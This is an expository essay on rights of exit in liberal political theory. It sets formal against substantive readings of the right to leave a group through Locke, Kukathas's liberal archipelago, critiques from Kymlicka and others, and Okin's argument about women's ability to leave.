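# The right to leave a group: formal and substantive rights of exit in liberal theory

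## What a right of exit is, and two ways to read it

In political theory, a right of exit is a member's right to leave a group, such as a church, a sect, an ethnic community or a commune. The term comes up mostly in a debate among liberals about illiberal groups, whose internal rules deny members freedoms or equalities that a liberal state grants its citizens. Nearly everyone in this debate thinks that members must be free to leave, but they disagree about what that freedom consists of and how much ill-treatment inside a group it can excuse.

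Groups restrict their members in ways that no liberal would accept from a government. In *Rights of Exit*, Green (1998) lists churches, ethnic groups, minority nations, universities, social clubs and families as groups that regulate what their members believe and how they behave. Many religions enforce sexist customs, some universities have strict speech codes, and church schools discriminate when they hire. Green observes that members who complain might well be told to "love it or leave it". This advice is hardly objectionable when given to a member of a chess club, but it is much harder to give to a girl whose family has arranged her marriage.

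A liberal state that tolerates groups has to decide whether to step in to protect their weaker members. If it leaves a group alone, the burden of toleration falls on the group's internal minorities, such as women, children and dissenters. If it steps in, it overrides a way of life that other members value, and sometimes the wishes of the people it means to protect. Ben-Porath (2010), in *Exit Rights and Entrance Paths*, describes such a case from Texas, involving a ranch of the Fundamentalist Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-Day Saints, a polygamous sect. After allegations of forced underage marriage, child abuse and rape, officials removed 439 children and young women from the ranch, although some of the women had expressed other wishes.

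The freedom to leave seems to offer a way around this choice. If members can go, then those who stay have accepted the rules, and the state may leave the group alone. Dudek (2014), in *Krytycznie o „wyjściu”*, a critical study of the idea, finds this reasoning across much of the literature on multiculturalism and points out that it also suits governments, since doing nothing requires little of them. He objects that it creates two classes of citizens, because people outside illiberal groups get the state's full protection unconditionally, while people inside them must first leave to get it. This is a good objection to any theory that treats exit as a substitute for all other protection, but it has much less force against a theory in which the state enforces certain basic rights inside the group as well as a right of exit.

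### Locke's voluntary church

The idea that a group may make its own rules because its members can leave is much older than multiculturalism. In *A Letter Concerning Toleration* (1689), Locke defined a church as "a voluntary society of men" who join to worship God in the way they judge acceptable to him. He wrote that "nobody is born a member of any church", and he could imagine nothing more absurd than children inheriting their parents' religion as they inherit land.

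Locke's reason was that true religion consists in the inward persuasion of the mind, which outward force cannot produce, and that worship without conviction does the soul no good. The hope of salvation is therefore the only proper reason to join a church or stay in it, and a man who comes to think its doctrine mistaken should be as free to leave as he was to join. The church, in turn, may expel a member who persists in breaking its rules. Expulsion is its heaviest penalty, and it may not touch what Locke called civil interests (life, liberty, health, money, lands, houses). The expelled man loses his share of the bread and wine at communion, but he has no complaint, because other people's money paid for them.

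Locke's account did not accurately describe how people came to belong to religious groups in the seventeenth century, and it does not now. Parents have their children baptised or circumcised, teach them the prayers, choose their schools and often have a say in whom they marry. By the time a person could choose to join, she has been a member for twenty years. Locke could fairly answer that he was describing what can bind a person to a church, not how she came to belong to it. Liberals of every kind still accept that birth by itself creates no obligation to a church. But this supports a smaller conclusion than people usually draw. It shows that a member born into a group may leave, but not that a member who stays has agreed to anything, because she never stood outside and chose to come in.

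A further difficulty is that some groups control much more of their members' lives than others. Members of Locke's church share only worship, so they lose little in this world by leaving. The groups that worry liberals today are often what Ben-Porath calls comprehensive communities, whose laws, institutions and practices regulate the full range of their members' activities. Her examples include the Amish, the Satmar Hasidim (a strictly Orthodox Jewish community) and the Texas sect. In such groups, a person's neighbours, employer, landlord and relatives may all belong to the same body as her minister.

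An invented case will make the later arguments easier to compare. A 35-year-old woman has lived in a religious commune since birth. She had eight years of schooling at the commune's own school and has worked in its kitchens and fields ever since. The commune owns her house and holds all property in common, so she has no savings. Her parents, siblings, husband and children all live there. The gate is open, and the law of the country lets her leave whenever she likes.

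The commune could technically meet Locke's condition that a church leave civil goods alone, because she owns nothing that it could keep. In a similar case that Green cites, *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), two men sued for a share of the communal assets after being expelled from a colony of Hutterites, a Christian people who hold their goods in common. The Supreme Court of Canada refused the claim and upheld the group's religious autonomy. Unlike the two men, the commune member would be leaving by choice, but she could expect to leave with just as little.

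### Three things a right to leave can mean

It is easy to agree that the commune member has a right to leave, partly because the phrase can mean several things.

A right of exit can mean that the commune member has no duty to stay. She wrongs nobody by leaving, and nobody may sue her, prosecute her or send her back for it. States have not always granted even this. A serf who left the manor without permission broke the law, and so does a convert in a country that punishes apostasy. But the absence of a duty gives her little protection. Two passengers heading for the last free seat on a train are both at liberty to take it, and neither wrongs the other by getting there first. If the commune member had only this kind of liberty, the elders would not wrong her by getting in her way.

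A right of exit can mean that a member has a claim against others not to be stopped from leaving. The group's elders then have a duty not to lock her in, threaten her or drag her back, and the state must enforce that duty, for example by sending the police if she calls. Some cases are arguable. Hiding her identity papers surely counts as stopping her, but refusing to speak to her after she leaves probably doesn't, since the people who stay may also choose their company. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Association* treats the freedom to dissociate, from particular people or from people in general, as part of the same subject as the freedom to associate. Both the leaver and the relatives who shun her for leaving rely on the freedom to dissociate.

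Or it can mean that she has a claim to the means of leaving: a few months' rent, a place to go, enough schooling to find work, and some idea of how people outside the commune live. Honouring this claim takes more than standing aside, because somebody has to supply these things, and saying that she has a right to leave does not settle who. It might be the commune, out of property that her work helped to build up, or it might be the taxpayer. Part of the responsibility might have fallen on her parents and teachers some twenty years ago, when they decided how long she would stay at school. Each answer has its opponents, and much of the disagreement about exit is about who should provide the means.

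### The formal and the substantive reading

A member has a *formal* right of exit if she has no duty to stay and has a claim that others not stop her from leaving. Neither force nor law keeps her in the group, and the right does not depend on what she would lose by leaving. She has a *substantive* right of exit if she also has the knowledge, abilities and acceptable alternatives she needs to use the formal right. Okin (2002), in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny*, calls this a "realistic" right, and the two words mean the same thing here. An *exit cost* is anything a member loses by leaving, such as income, property, family, standing or the hope of salvation.

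The best-known defender of the formal reading is Chandran Kukathas, who holds that members who would lose a great deal by leaving are still free to decide whether to leave. The Mises Institute's *The Inviolable Conscience* quotes his book *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003): "The magnitude of the cost does not affect the freedom". Okin replies that a right many women are in no position to use does little to protect them. Baccarini and Perhat, in *Living According to Conscience*, share Kukathas's wish to protect freedom of conscience, but they also find a bare right against coercion insufficient and want people to have the capabilities to leave. Dudek finds that versions of the right that include some help from the state are far more common in the literature than the purely formal one.

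The substantive reading differs slightly from the claim to the means of leaving, although writers often confuse them. A substantive right describes a person's situation. Suppose the commune member had a well-off aunt in the next town who kept a room ready for her. She would have somewhere to go and someone to explain the place to her, even though nobody owed her either. The claim to the means matters when a member has no such help. A theorist who thinks that only a substantive right protects people must then say that somebody has a duty to provide what is missing, or accept that some members will go unprotected.

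The formal reading is also easier to apply than the substantive one. Whether a member is barred from leaving usually has a clear answer. Whether a member knows enough, can do enough and has an acceptable place to go is a matter of degree, so someone must draw a line. No sensible standard would require that members lose nothing by leaving. Ben-Porath reports Jacob Levy's remark that a culture people could leave without losing anything would not be a culture at all. A defender of the formal reading can also fairly ask whether "acceptable" should be judged by the standard of the member, the commune or the society outside.

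The commune member fairly clearly has a formal right of exit, since no law obliges her to stay, nobody bars the gate, and the police would help her if somebody did. Whether she has a substantive right is doubtful, because that depends on facts the formal reading leaves out. Eight years in the commune's own school have given her no certificate that an employer would recognise. She has never rented a room, held a bank account or applied for a job. She would need somewhere to sleep on the first night, and everyone she could ask lives in the commune. She might still manage, as people with less have done, and decent public housing and adult education would make that much more likely. So she may lack a substantive right, but one would have to know more about the society outside the commune to be sure.

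Her brother might be better placed to leave. Suppose he drives the commune's lorry to market every week, knows the buyers and has been offered a job more than once. He has the same formal right to leave as his sister and a much better chance of using it, but a theorist who looks only at the formal right will treat them as equal.

### Toleration first or autonomy first

Which reading a liberal prefers depends largely on what they think liberalism is for. Weinstock's *Value Pluralism, Autonomy and Toleration* distinguishes autonomy liberals from toleration liberals, whom Ben-Porath calls diversity liberals. Autonomy liberals think rights should protect citizens' autonomy, the capacity to examine, choose and revise one's own way of life. Few if any of them believe that only an independent, self-directed life is worth living. On their view, a nun can live well in obedience, provided she has in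 some sense chosen it. Toleration liberals count autonomy as one value among others. They think a life of deference to tradition can be good even if the person living it never reflected on it and endorsed it.

In practice, the two camps disagree about schooling and internal minorities. Toleration liberals tend to support parents who withdraw their children from schooling they see as hostile to their faith, as the Amish parents did in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), where the United States Supreme Court let them end it after the eighth grade. Autonomy liberals tend to be sceptical of such withdrawals. If a group limits the education and careers of women, autonomy liberals think this is wrong and that the state should, other things equal, put it right. On Weinstock's account, toleration liberals tend to see nothing for the state to put right as long as the women are able to leave. Their theory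 therefore relies far more on exit, and it matters more to them what counts as being able to leave.

The formal and substantive readings only partly match the divide between toleration and autonomy liberals. Kukathas, a toleration liberal, takes the formal reading, and Okin, an autonomy liberal, takes the substantive one. Fagan reports in *Escaping the Cultural Context of Human Rights* that Kukathas would tolerate cultural communities so long as they do not impede their members' exit, and would not require them to be liberal in outlook. William Galston and Jeff Spinner-Halev are also toleration liberals, but they fit the formal reading less well. Ben-Porath quotes Galston as relying on exit rights "suitably understood" and Spinner-Halev as relying on a "real" right of exit. Both use these qualifiers to exclude something, presumably a right that leaves members free to go but with nothing to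 go to.

Weinstock suspects that autonomy liberals and toleration liberals are closer than they look. Some toleration liberals, such as Galston, start from value pluralism, the thesis that there are many genuine values and no common scale on which to rank them. They object that autonomy liberals put one value above the rest. Weinstock replies that value pluralism is a claim about how things are, and that pluralists presumably think it better, other things equal, for people to hold true beliefs than false ones. But the groups they most want to tolerate, such as the Amish, live as though there were one right way to live, so pluralists also have a reason to wish that the Amish would change. This weakens their objection somewhat, but it weakens the case for toleration less, because one can wish that people would change their minds without thinking that the state should bring this about. Weinstock's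 reply also doesn't apply to Kukathas, who, on Fagan's account, argues that autonomy cannot supply an agreed basis for political authority because many communities do not recognise it as an ideal at all.

Both camps would agree that the commune member, at 35, may leave. In her case, they disagree mostly about what the state should have done when her schooling stopped at 14.

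## Kukathas: being free to leave is enough

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas would let a group impose almost any rules on its members, as long as they have a formal right to leave. He also thinks the state owes minority groups no special rights to help them keep their cultures. In *Illiberal groups in a liberal society*, a review of Kukathas's main book, Norton (2003) calls the book contrarian because recent left-leaning liberals would give minority groups special rights and expect them to treat their own members as liberals would.

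Parekh, in *Varied Moral World*, places Kukathas in the middle of a range of liberal views. Michael Oakeshott and John Gray would leave a minority alone if it met basic conditions of civility, such as not practising murder or inciting hatred against outsiders. Kukathas would also require it to let dissenters leave. Will Kymlicka goes further and wants minorities to respect basic liberties, encourage personal autonomy and treat the sexes equally.

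### The quarrel with Kymlicka

Kukathas set out his position in *Are there any Cultural Rights?* (1992), which largely argues against Kymlicka. The title alludes to an essay by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who argued that anyone who believes in moral rights must also accept one natural right, everyone's equal claim to freedom. Kukathas similarly argues that if anyone has any fundamental rights, one of them is the right to leave a community whose terms she no longer accepts.

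Kymlicka starts from freedom of choice. People get their options, and their sense of what those options mean, from a culture with its own language, schools, media and economy. A minority can lose its culture even if no one persecutes it, because the majority can outbid it for resources and outvote it on policy. He concludes that justice sometimes requires special rights for minorities, such as self-government for indigenous peoples or an exemption from motorcycle-helmet laws for Sikhs.

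A group could use these rights to oppress its own members, so Kymlicka divides the claims a group can make into two kinds. *External protections* are claims against the larger society, which shield the group from other people's decisions. *Challenging the Right of Exit ‘Remedy’* (Fagan, 2006) gives the example of indigenous land rights in North America that restrict outsiders' access to title. *Internal restrictions* are claims against the group's own members, which allow it to suppress dissent. The survey article *Multiculturalism as Fairness* (Kukathas, 2002; first published in 1997) quotes Kymlicka's rule that liberals "can and should endorse certain external protections", where these make relations between groups fairer, but should reject internal restrictions that stop members from questioning traditional authorities.

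Halley, in *Culture Constrains*, doubts that the two kinds can be separated so neatly. She reports that Kymlicka thinks religious groups violate liberal norms when they take their children out of public schools so that the children will not be tempted to leave the group. She replies that raising a child in any culture also instils that culture in the child. The land rights raise a similar difficulty, because a rule that keeps outsiders from buying land also keeps a member from selling her plot to the highest bidder and leaving with the money. So the distinction sorts rules by their purposes better than by their effects, and a state that applied it strictly would have to look into many families and land registers.

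Kukathas rejects both kinds of cultural rights. In his view, only individuals have rights, and a group's claim to live in its own way is just its members' claim to associate as they please. This position leaves groups with more power over their members than Kymlicka would allow. A group that receives nothing special from the state does not owe it liberal behaviour in return. And if the group's authority comes from people's freedom to associate, outsiders have no standing to correct the terms on which its members associate.

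Kymlicka replied in the same journal that year with *The Rights of Minority Cultures* (1992), objecting that a person whom the group has deprived of schooling and knowledge of the outside world has no substantial freedom to leave. Kukathas published a rejoinder later in the year, but the two never came to agree. Norton traces their disagreement to their views of toleration. Kymlicka values toleration because it supports autonomy, so he thinks the state may stop tolerating a group that denies girls an education. Kukathas treats toleration as the first principle, and therefore holds that a group's failure to support autonomy gives nobody a reason to interfere.

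The 1997 article criticizes Kymlicka in a way that also raises a problem for Kukathas. Kymlicka gives stronger rights to national minorities, whom larger states took over, than to immigrants, who mostly chose to move. Kukathas answers that this division doesn't match who chose to belong to a minority. Migrant children and refugees did not choose to, while some adult Aboriginal people in Australia did. His table lists Aboriginal children, and Aboriginal people in remote areas, as involuntary members. A critic could ask how a group gets authority over people who, by Kukathas's own account, never chose to belong to it. Kukathas can reply that his argument doesn't depend on how people became members, only on nobody having the right to stop them from leaving.

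### From conscience to exit

Kukathas's argument starts from conscience, which, as Baccarini and Perhat report, he regards as the most important human motive. People suffer when they act against their conscience, and some have preferred to die rather than do so. He concludes that nobody should have to live in a way that she cannot in good conscience accept. This principle protects the heretic and also the orthodox believer, whom Kukathas consistently keeps in mind.

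Few people can live by their conscience on their own. A religious life usually requires other people who keep the same holy days, follow the same rules about food and will marry one's children. Freedom of conscience therefore requires freedom of association, which includes the freedom to set rules for those who join and to exclude those who break them. Norton notes that in Kukathas's theory this freedom is valuable even to people with no interest in freedom. Freedom of speech is of little use to someone who never wants to hear her faith questioned, but freedom of association lets her live among people who won't question it.

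The right to leave follows fairly directly from the freedom to associate, which is meant to keep people from having to live against their conscience. If a group could hold a member who had come to think its way of life wrong, she would have to do just that. Kukathas calls the freedom to dissociate a "first corollary" of the freedom to associate.

In a passage that Fagan quotes, Kukathas describes the right to leave as "the right to repudiate authority", which arises from the "no-right" of any authority to make people become or remain members. A member therefore needs no permission to leave, and no reason beyond wanting to. The right is also inalienable and holds whether or not the community recognises it. If a monk vows to stay in his monastery for life and then leaves, his abbot has no right to force him back, even if the abbot believes he will be damned for breaking the vow.

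Kukathas's final step is the controversial one. He argues that exit is "the individual's only fundamental right" and that every other right either derives from it or comes from the community. Whether a woman can inherit, divorce or speak at the assembly therefore depends on the rules of her group. If the rules deny her these things, she can leave, but no outside court ought to hear her complaint.

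The earlier steps show that a theory built on conscience must include a right to leave, but they do not establish this last step, because other rights might be equally fundamental. To exclude them, Kukathas needs the premise that enforcing any other right would make some people live by values they reject. He does hold this premise. Baccarini and Perhat quote his remark that honouring freedom of conscience must include letting people "reject the freedom of conscience as a value". If a court ordered a sect to give women an equal vote, members who believed that God had forbidden it would have to live under an arrangement they thought sinful. Many of those members would be women, which makes the argument harder to dismiss than it first looks.

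Kukathas's argument leaves out the possibility that a group's rules may express the consciences of some members and not others. When dissenters and the majority disagree, he would have them separate. He adds that the terms of separation cannot be a matter of fundamental right, because the two sides dispute what is fundamentally right. This approach is sensible for a quarrel between two congregations, but it is much less helpful when one side holds the land, the money and the keys to the meeting house, because without agreed terms that side will keep them.

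### Fatima and Meliha

Kukathas illustrates his idea of freedom with a woman called Fatima. She lives in a village where a woman's role is to be a wife and mother. She has accepted this role and does not want to live anywhere else, and nobody forbids her to leave. Kukathas counts both her and her society as free. He writes that she remains free even if she is "ignorant of the possibility of leaving or living differently", because a person who has not rejected her life is not living it against her will.

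Baccarini and Perhat argue that the example works only because Fatima is content. They imagine Meliha, who lives in a closed community where her husband and tradition determine everything more important than what to cook for dinner. She finds her community's worldview morally outrageous and her own condition unjust. Nobody would stop her from leaving, but she stays because she doesn't know there are communities where women live differently.

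This objection is better than the usual complaint that people like Fatima are not autonomous, because it relies on nothing Kukathas rejects. Meliha, who has never asked for an examined life, lives in a way she cannot in good conscience accept, and Kukathas began by saying that nobody should have to do that. His proposal that dissenters should separate from the majority does not help her, since she cannot ask for a separation she has never heard of.

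Kukathas could repair his theory with a fairly small change, by requiring that every adult know that she may leave and that there are other places to live. This would commit him to very little about autonomy, and Fatima could still ignore what she had learnt. But somebody would have to tell Meliha, if necessary against her elders' wishes, and the right of exit would then include more than the absence of force. Baccarini and Perhat think he would soon have to go further, because if Meliha knew about the outside world but lacked the skills to live in it, she would still have no decent alternative.

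### Islands in a sea of toleration

In *The Liberal Archipelago*, Kukathas (2003) develops the argument into a model of a whole society. He pictures a free society as an archipelago "of competing and overlapping jurisdictions", rather than a hierarchy with the state at the top and lesser bodies holding whatever powers it grants them. Each island is a community that its members run by their own rules, and the sea between the islands is mutual toleration. The society as a whole is liberal if people may form islands and leave them, even if the islands themselves are not liberal.

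The metaphor is slightly misleading, because islands do not overlap and these jurisdictions do. A nurse may be subject to her church on marriage, to her professional body on how she treats patients and to her union on when she strikes. As Fagan explains, Kukathas thinks political theorists have spent too much effort on what authority should do and too little on who should have it. He thinks it should be divided among many bodies, with no single body holding all of it.

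The state therefore has a limited role. Fagan quotes Kukathas as saying that political authority should concern itself only with "upholding the framework of law within which individuals and groups can function peacefully". It should be indifferent to what makes a life good and to whether any particular culture survives. In *Czy Liberalny Archipelag rzeczywiście nie wymaga praw grupowych*, Dudek identifies the model's three principles as liberty of conscience, toleration and freedom of association, and notes that Kukathas repeatedly acknowledges an anarchist inspiration. He is not quite an anarchist, though, because he does not rule out every role for the state, as the Mises Institute's review points out.

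Kukathas takes his idea of toleration less from Locke than from Locke's contemporary Pierre Bayle, a French Protestant writer. Norton reports that Kukathas rates Bayle's *Philosophical Commentary* above Locke's *Letter*. According to Kukathas's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025), he co-edited the *Commentary* in 2005 and later published a defence of it called "Toleration without limits". Locke gave freedom to voluntary churches, and Kukathas extends it to groups that Locke would hardly have recognised as churches, including some that control nearly everything their members own.

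#### The fisherman of Kelantan

Kukathas argues that autonomy is not necessary for a good life. If it were, a society of illiberal communities would be a sad place, however freely people could leave them. He describes a Muslim fisherman in Kelantan, a state in Malaysia, who knows little of the world beyond his district and has no real means of evaluating his beliefs. But the man has enough to live on, family and friends, pride in his skill and a religion that gives his life meaning. Kukathas suggests that it may be in such a man's interest to be shielded from challenges to his view of the world.

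He adds that people who do value autonomy exercise it less than they suppose. Much of what they cherish most came to them through whim or accident. Few people survey the alternatives before they fall in love or start supporting a football team, and nobody thinks their lives are worse for it.

The fisherman is a good counterexample to the view that an unexamined life cannot be worth living, but few autonomy liberals hold that view. Their claim is the more modest one that people should be able to examine their lives if they want to. To counter it, Kukathas needs to show that having this ability would itself harm the fisherman. It might, if learning about other ways of life unsettled him and gave him nothing in return, but plenty of believers know about other religions and happily keep their own. The fisherman's village also treats him well, so we can learn little from the example about a daughter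 of his who wants to train as a doctor and whose family refuses to allow it.

#### Why not let the state reform the bad islands?

Kukathas accepts that his principles would protect some very unpleasant groups. He argues for leaving them alone partly because he has doubts about state intervention. Norton reports that Kukathas thinks forcing diverse groups into a common culture causes conflict, sometimes violent, and that he points to a long history of failed state interventions.

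Kukathas also objects to giving the state authority to reform groups. A state with the power to reform bad groups can also interfere with good ones, and its officials will decide which are which. The elders of one sect can make a few hundred people miserable, but those people can at least go somewhere else. People may have nowhere in the country to go if the national government enforces a mistaken view of how to live. On this view, many small authorities are safer than one large one, even if several of them are worse than the large one is likely to be.

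Critics reply that the result could be a "mosaic of tyrannies", a phrase Kukathas himself quotes. Norton accepts much of the theory, including a group's freedom to discriminate by sex or religion and to restrict its members' speech, but he thinks the state's failures justify caution rather than a general ban on intervention. He would have the state step in where a child needs medical care that her parents refuse, and "exit the child" if parents fall below minimal standards of care. This seems right. Liberal states have made parents send their children to school for more than a century, generally without civil conflict. The record is much worse where a state has tried to abolish a people's religion or language, but most governments can distinguish between the two policies, and a theory that treats them alike ignores that distinction.

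A rival version of the archipelago shows why Kukathas might resist even small additions. Michael Otsuka, whose proposal Baccarini and Perhat discuss, would also let people form illiberal societies, but only if the young receive an education that lets them choose between societies and leave without ruining themselves. He admits that these duties could threaten the survival of illiberal communities. Baccarini and Perhat infer that the leaders of such communities would eventually stop fulfilling them, and that only a central power with a constitution could then compel them to resume. But once a central power sets the curriculum on every island, the arrangement looks much like an ordinary liberal state with tolerant laws. They take this as a reason to prefer the liberal state. Kukathas could use the same reasoning to argue that a true archipelago must do without Otsuka's conditions.

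### The limits he accepts

Kukathas does set some limits on what a group may do to its members. In 1992 he backed up the freedom to leave with prohibitions on slavery and physical coercion, and he also ruled out cruel treatment. These limits are weaker in practice than they sound, since he concedes in a 2002 essay that the liberal order he wants can contain female genital mutilation, ritual scarring and "the physical oppression of women", and that it leaves children at the mercy of their groups. He calls such practices horrible or harmful, but he accepts the result because he is more afraid of giving the state authority to decide what is morally right where people's ethical standards differ.

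A ban on physical coercion is hard to reconcile with a social order in which the physical oppression of women continues. Perhaps Kukathas means that such acts are wrong but that no outside authority is entitled to stop all of them, in which case the ban does little for a woman whose group ignores it. If he means that the state should enforce the ban, the state may intervene in a group to protect a member who has not asked to leave, and exit is no longer the only right that outsiders will uphold.

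Leslie Green objects that Kukathas's premises do not support the limits. The ban on slavery is the easiest to defend, because a slave is by definition someone who may not leave. A ban on using force to keep people in is part of the right of exit itself. But suppose a sect flogs members who break the Sabbath, everyone knows about the rule, and members are free to leave before and after the flogging. If exit is the only fundamental right, and members have other rights only where the group grants them, it is hard to see which right the flogging violates.

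A defender could answer that violence makes people afraid to leave, which is often true. But this justifies protecting victims only to the extent that the violence keeps them in the group. It would not protect a man who is flogged but remains unafraid and able to leave. The defender could also say that people have a basic interest in not suffering cruelty, whatever their group believes. That is surely a better reason, but it appeals to a value that some groups reject, and Kukathas rejects such appeals for education or equality. If he allows one for cruelty, he needs to explain why he doesn't allow the others. He might say that nearly every culture recognises cruelty as an evil, while far fewer see a lack of schooling as one. That position is defensible, but it would rest on agreement about what harms people, and no longer on freedom of association alone.

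Baccarini and Perhat raise a related problem about toleration. Some people's consciences tell them to prevent sin wherever they find it, including among their neighbours. Kukathas forbids such people to interfere with another group or to hold a member who wants to leave. He is right to forbid it, but he is overriding their consciences for the sake of someone else's freedom, which is much the same as what liberals ask for when they want every child to learn to read.

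### An archipelago without a mainland

The right to leave a group is of little use to a person with nowhere to go. Kukathas recognised this in his 1992 article, where he held that a *substantive* freedom to leave depends on a wider society that is open to people who want to leave their groups. He meant "substantive" in a narrower sense than his critics do, since an open society does not ensure that a member has the knowledge or skills to enter it. But his condition does concern where she can go if she leaves, as well as what keeps her in the group.

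The condition seems to have disappeared from the 2003 book. On Baccarini and Perhat's reading, the book limits a community's authority only by requiring it not to force people to stay and to tolerate other communities. If people can be free without knowing that they can leave, they can presumably also be free with nowhere to go. Kukathas now also holds that people who would lose a great deal by leaving are no less free to leave, so he has less reason to ask what they will find outside.

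Jeff Spinner-Halev, who defends toleration but wants the right of exit to be real, objects that the archipelago has no mainstream society for people to enter when they leave a group. In an actual liberal country, someone who leaves a sect enters a large and fairly anonymous society, where she can rent a room, find work and send her children to school without first joining anything. The archipelago offers only more islands, and if each is a closed community with its own creed, a woman who leaves one will have to submit to another or live outside them all. Fagan asks the same question, "exit into what?", about real minorities, citing abused Hindu wives in the Netherlands who would lose their whole community by leaving a marriage.

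Freedom of association, as Kukathas understands it, gives a member the right to leave her community, but it also gives every other community the right to refuse her. If they all refuse, she has nowhere to live, even though nobody has wronged her. The right to leave does not include a right to enter another community, and she needs both in a world made up entirely of associations.

Kukathas can reply that nothing in his model prevents an island from being large, mixed and undemanding. A city such as London could be one of the jurisdictions, and competing islands might want new members badly enough to take in strangers. People who leave can also found their own island if they have land and company. Kukathas has since argued for open borders between states, most fully in a 2021 book, so he must care whether people can get in somewhere. But these replies show only that an archipelago could offer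 leavers a good place to go. They would have the same formal right to leave if it offered them nothing.

The objection matters less for policy than for theory. Canada and the Netherlands are not about to become archipelagos, and for now their illiberal groups have a mainstream society around them. But that society is open to leavers because a state keeps its streets safe, enforces contracts with strangers, forbids most landlords and employers to turn people away for their religion, and pays for schools and hospitals that admit anyone. Much of this goes beyond keeping the peace between groups. A formal right of exit works tolerably well in Canada partly because Canada is not an archipelago. Kukathas would do better to restore the condition he set in 1992, though he would then have to say who should keep the wider society open.

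### His verdict on the commune member

On Kukathas's view, the 35-year-old woman in the commune is free because she has the formal right to leave. It doesn't matter that she has spent her whole life in one place or has never seriously thought of leaving. If she is content, she is in the same position as Fatima. If she is unhappy but stays because she cannot face losing her family, she has made a hard choice between two things she cares about, and Kukathas would say people make such choices freely all the time.

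He would find no injustice in her schooling either. Her parents and the commune acted on their beliefs about how to raise a child, and they had no duty to prepare her for a life they thought wrong. She would also have no fundamental right to a share of the property when she left. If the commune's rules gave departing members six months' rent, she could claim it, but if they gave nothing, she would have to rely on the generosity of others, since she has no savings.

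She would easily meet Kukathas's 1992 condition, because there is an ordinary town down the road where nobody will ask her to join a church. Unlike Meliha, she would also know that the town exists. Her case is therefore relatively favourable to Kukathas, but many people will still feel that something is wrong if a woman of 35 can leave only if she takes nothing with her.

Her children make the case harder. The right to leave belongs to each individual, but a child of six cannot decide to use it, and Kukathas admits that his theory leaves children at the mercy of their groups. Suppose she wants to take her children and her husband wants to keep them in the commune. Both parents act from conscience, and neither is trying to stop the other from leaving. Kukathas would have the two sides separate, but he also says that no fundamental right settles the terms, which include where the children will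 live. If the commune's elders decide, she will probably have to choose between leaving and staying with her children. If a family court decides, the state will be making the sort of judgement about how to live that Kukathas wanted to keep it from making.

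## Okin: a right that women cannot use does not protect them

Kukathas gives every member of a group the same right to leave it. The feminist political philosopher Susan Moller Okin objected that members are not equally able to use this right, and that women and girls are often the least able. She made this objection most fully in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny*. The objection depends on a view of family life that she had worked out in several earlier papers on whether liberals can support both the equality of the sexes and the claims of minority cultures.

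### From group rights to exit

Okin's essay *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* appeared in the October/November 1997 issue of Boston Review and became the title essay of a book in 1999. She argued that respect for minority cultures often conflicts with sex equality, and that liberals should therefore resist claims to special group rights. The title made her sound blunter than she was, and Anne Phillips mentions in *Multiculturalism without Culture* (2007) that Okin later regretted it. In a talk with the same title, Okin said she had no simple answer and wanted above all to point out a real tension.

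Okin gave the argument at greater length in *Feminism and Multiculturalism* (1998), which addresses liberals such as Kymlicka. They defend group rights on the grounds that individuals need a culture of their own to develop self-respect and the ability to choose how to live. Okin replies that members of a culture have different roles, so we have to know a person's role before we can say what the culture does for her. A boy raised to lead prayers and manage the family's money may well gain self-respect from his culture, but his sister, raised in the same community to serve him, may not.

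Okin thinks liberals missed this because they looked for discrimination in formal and public rules, while much of the inequality arises at home. Religious and cultural minorities often most want control over personal law, which covers marriage, divorce, custody, family property and inheritance. These rules usually affect women's lives much more than men's. The division of work at home also affects who has time for the community's public life, where members make the rules for both public life and the home.

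Okin also claims that one of the principal aims of most cultures is the control of women by men. This is much harder to prove, and her argument about exit requires only that the rules of many groups burden women more than men, whether or not anyone intended it.

Kukathas could have accepted much of this, since he also opposes group rights. But a group that receives no subsidy or exemption can still raise its daughters to obey, and he would say that they are free to leave. Okin therefore had to ask whether women raised this way are able to leave.

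### Who can use the right to leave

In the 2002 article, Okin criticises Kukathas, Joseph Raz and William Galston for relying on exit without asking who can use it. Raz and Galston want exit to be more than a formal right, but in her view they pay too little attention to the different positions of women and men. If liberals excuse a group's treatment of women on the grounds that the women may leave, leaving must be a realistic option for them. Okin gives three reasons why it often is not. Girls tend to get less education than boys, they marry early or marry men their parents chose, and their upbringing lowers their self-esteem and ties their identity to the family.

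A woman who leaves her group needs enough schooling to read a lease, speak the language of the wider society and do paid work. What a school teaches her matters as well as how long she attends. Okin had already raised this point against Avishai Margalit and Moshe Halbertal, who defend public funding for ultra-Orthodox Jewish education. Kukathas (2001) reports in *Is feminism bad for multiculturalism?* that she objected that the boys' schooling prepares them only for a life of religious study, and that the girls' schooling is designed to make that life easier for the boys. She insisted that an education concerned with the pupil's own well-being must include the right to leave the group.

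The example supports Okin less than it seems to, because the boys also finish school unprepared for any other life. Ultra-Orthodox girls in Israel often get more secular teaching than their brothers, since many of them will have to support a husband who studies. Patriarchal groups often give girls a worse education than boys, but not all do, so anyone who uses Okin's argument against a particular group has to check whether that group does.

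Marriage can make leaving impractical before a girl is old enough to do it. A girl who marries at sixteen will probably stop going to school, may soon have a child, and may move in with her husband's relatives. By the time she can legally live where she likes, leaving means either giving up any children or supporting them alone. Her husband is likely to be older and better able to earn a living, so he has less to fear from leaving, even if they are equally unhappy.

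Before Okin's article, Kukathas had argued that immigrant communities may try to live by their own customs but cannot expect the wider society to enforce them, and that British courts rightly annulled marriages that women had entered under duress. Kukathas reports Okin's reply that this amounts to telling parents they may coerce a daughter if they can get away with it. An annulment helps only a daughter who is willing to go to court against her family, and the family can make that extremely difficult. Okin wanted the state to make clear, by education and if necessary by punishment, that it would not tolerate forced marriage. Parliament moved in her direction in 2014, when it made forcing someone to marry a crime in England and Wales.

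Lack of schooling and early marriage limit a woman's ability to leave, and her upbringing can keep her from wanting to. Okin points out that children first form a sense of themselves and their abilities at home. If a girl learns there that her brothers' wishes count for more than hers, and that a good woman is an obedient daughter and wife, she may not think of unequal treatment as a wrong. Even if she does, she may be unable to picture herself apart from her family. Okin concludes that when women have absorbed a sense of inferiority from birth, their willingness to put up with a custom is little evidence that it is legitimate.

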